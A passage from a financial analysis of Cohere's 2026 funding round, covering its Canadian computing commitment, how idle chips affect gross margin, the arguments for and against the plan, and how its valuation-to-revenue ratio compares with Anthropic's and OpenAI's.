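A full $5 billion would be more than three times what Cohere had raised before, and would cover about 15 months of Anthropic's training costs at the 2025 rate.

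### A commitment to computing capacity

In February, Cohere told investors it was insulated from the market's "speculative excesses". That was mostly fair for the business it had built by then, because customers bought most of the chips and would have owned most of the idle machines if demand for AI had collapsed.

The October plan changes that, because it includes the C$1.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) Cohere has promised for computing in Canada by 2030. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, gives a broader figure of $4 billion for research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, which probably includes the C$1.7 billion. The $4 billion is presumably in Canadian dollars, like the article's other amounts, which would make it about US$2.9 billion, or $570 million a year over five years, twice Cohere's current gross profit. OpenAI spent about $2.9 billion on research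 each month in early 2026.

The $1.2 billion would buy about 20,000 chips at the price Mistral paid in March, or fewer if the money also has to pay for buildings and power. Spread over an assumed five years, it would add $240 million a year to Cohere's costs. Cohere could comfortably afford that if its gross profit keeps growing at roughly its present rate. If growth stopped now, the chips alone would use up most of its gross profit.

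In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, 25 times what Cohere has promised to commit in Canada. Relative to revenue, though, the two commitments are similar. Anthropic's was worth a little over three years of revenue at its year-end run rate of about $9 billion, and Cohere's is worth three years of its ARR. Anthropic was still taking the bigger risk, because it had also signed deals with other suppliers.

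The shift has limits. Cohere may lease some of the capacity instead of buying it, since "commit" allows for either. It also won't design its own chips. *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips* (Nichols, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are designing theirs. Staying out of chip design spares Cohere a very expensive project but leaves it dependent on suppliers such as Nvidia.

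### What idle chips do to gross margin

A hypothetical supplier hosts models for its customers and rents chips only as it needs them. For every $100 of revenue, it spends $20 on chips and $10 on support, so its gross margin is always 70%.

It then considers buying a cluster that can serve up to $200 million of revenue a year. The cluster would cost $32 million a year to own and run, however much it is used. At full use that is $16 per $100 of revenue, a fifth cheaper than renting.

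| Share of the cluster in use | Revenue | Cluster | Support | Gross margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | $200 million | $32 million | $20 million | 74% |
| 80% | $160 million | $32 million | $16 million | 70% |
| 50% | $100 million | $32 million | $10 million | 58% |
| 25% | $50 million | $32 million | $5 million | 26% |

Owning the chips instead of renting them raises the supplier's margin by four percentage points if it uses the whole cluster, but lowers it by 12 if it uses only half. It has to use at least 80% of the capacity to match renting. A supplier with many customers in different time zones might manage that, but one that serves a few dozen banks during Canadian office hours would struggle.

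These margins assume that the supplier books the whole cluster as a cost of revenue. If it uses the idle half to train models, it can book $16 million as research, which raises its gross margin from 58% to 74% even though it still spends the same $32 million. Whether the supplier is better off than when it rented depends on whether the extra training was worth the money, which gross margin doesn't measure.

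This kind of accounting will matter for Cohere because its new capacity is meant for long-term training, according to Sacra. Cohere could therefore keep reporting a gross margin of about 70% while the cost of its chips increased its operating loss. If the investment returned less than expected, the effect would appear first in Cohere's cash and losses, which it does not publish.

### The case for the plan

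Cohere (2026) said the round would help it meet rapidly growing demand for secure AI that customers can control, and its ARR had risen by more than 165% in a year. Contracting for computing capacity early can also be cheaper, as Anthropic found when it had to rent at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. A small developer with little bargaining power might fare worse in a shortage.

According to Fortune (2026), Gomez also makes the political argument that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers and build systems they control from end to end. Fortune cites Epoch AI data showing that the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power. If Gomez is right, training capacity in Canada is part of what Cohere sells. A government worried about losing access to American AI has reason to ask where its supplier will train the next model.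 The co-founders published a post titled *Who gets to build the frontier for AI* alongside the funding announcement. Its theme is more ambitious than the capital efficiency Cohere had stressed in February.

The Prime Minister of Canada also expects the investment to let Cohere develop "far more advanced models and products". Public money has an advantage because a government that wants a domestic supplier may be more patient than a fund that has to return money to its own investors.

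### The objections

By owning or leasing chips for years, Cohere takes on the costs that its business model avoided. Its computing was supposed to grow with demand, but the Canadian commitment sets a minimum amount and a deadline regardless of demand. The government pays in stages and checks progress against Cohere's promises, so cutting back during a slump, when Cohere would most need the money, could put later payments at risk.

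The political argument is also weaker for running models than for training them. A ministry that runs Cohere's software in its own building gains nothing from Cohere's chips until it needs a new version. Cohere will probably train that version on American chips, so "end to end" cannot include the hardware. American export rules could still delay a Canadian cluster, although chips already installed would keep working.

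Cohere's existing customers mostly need good search and competent models that fit on a couple of chips, which don't require $2.9 billion of research and infrastructure. Its new ambition, training frontier models, might require a good deal more, if the leading developers' spending is any guide. The plan makes most sense if Cohere can train models somewhat behind the best ones at a small fraction of the cost, and sell them to customers who care more about control than about a small gain in quality. That seems possible because cheaper methods spread quickly between developers, though developers that give their models away can use the same methods.

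Cohere is now more vulnerable to a loss of investor enthusiasm than it was in February, because its gross profit can't pay for its plan. Raising the money early protects it for a while. A company with several billion dollars in the bank can survive a crash that would ruin one still looking for funding, provided it hasn't already promised the money to chip suppliers.

### Price compared with revenue

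In autumn 2025, Asplund compared Cohere's valuation-to-revenue ratio with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Later figures allow the same comparison between Cohere and Anthropic.

| | Valuation | ARR or annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cohere, autumn 2025 | $7 billion | $150 million | 46.7 |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | $500 billion | $13 billion | 38.5 |
| Anthropic, autumn 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 36.6 |
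| Cohere, October 2026, before new money | $20.5 billion | about $400 million | about 51 |
| Cohere, October 2026, if the round fills | $25.5 billion | about $400 million | about 64 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | nearly $1,300 billion | about $80 billion | about 16 |

The figure of 51 is a better measure of Cohere's business than 64, which also counts the cash investors are putting in. Anthropic's valuation is from the close of its first day of trading. The 2025 multiples for OpenAI and Anthropic are slightly too high because Asplund divided autumn valuations by revenue from July, when both companies were smaller.

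OpenAI is still unlisted, so it has no market price for the same month. On annualised revenue of about $50 billion, it would be worth about $800 billion at Anthropic's multiple and about $2.6 trillion at Cohere's.

Cohere's valuation relative to revenue was somewhat higher than Anthropic's in 2025 and is now about three times as high. Growth doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year before, while Cohere's ARR was 2.65 times as high. Margins don't explain it either. Cohere's investors are paying about $73 for each dollar of annual gross profit, while Anthropic's are paying about $25 even at a margin of 65%, the low end of the range estimated earlier.

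This may be partly because a small company has more room to grow. Cohere could increase its revenue tenfold by winning a modest share of the market, whereas Anthropic would need $800 billion a year to do the same. The buyers also differ. Thousands of investors, mostly hoping for a financial return, set Anthropic's price in a public market, while a few set Cohere's in private negotiations. The largest of Cohere's investors named so far also want other things, such as a national AI supplier or a tenant for a cloud service. Some may also have accepted a higher price because of protections in the deal. The C$35.7 billion is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary shareholders would pay.

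### Cohere's own listing

In Cohere's latest statement on a listing, Gomez told the Wall Street Journal in November 2026 that the timing was still uncertain. Rieger reports that when Anthropic's shares did well, Gomez congratulated the company and wrote that a very successful listing "is good for everyone". Rieger thinks Cohere is probably in no hurry to list, given the government's money and a fall in technology shares that same week.

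Valuation multiples give Cohere another reason to delay going public. At 16 times ARR, it would be worth about $6.5 billion, less than in September 2025 and about a third of the valuation its new investors have agreed to. A $25.5 billion valuation at that multiple would require ARR of about $1.6 billion, which Cohere would reach in the second half of 2028 if it kept growing by 20% a quarter. Public investors might well pay a higher multiple for a Canadian supplier with government backing, but Cohere would first have to give them a prospectus disclosing its revenue, training costs and losses.
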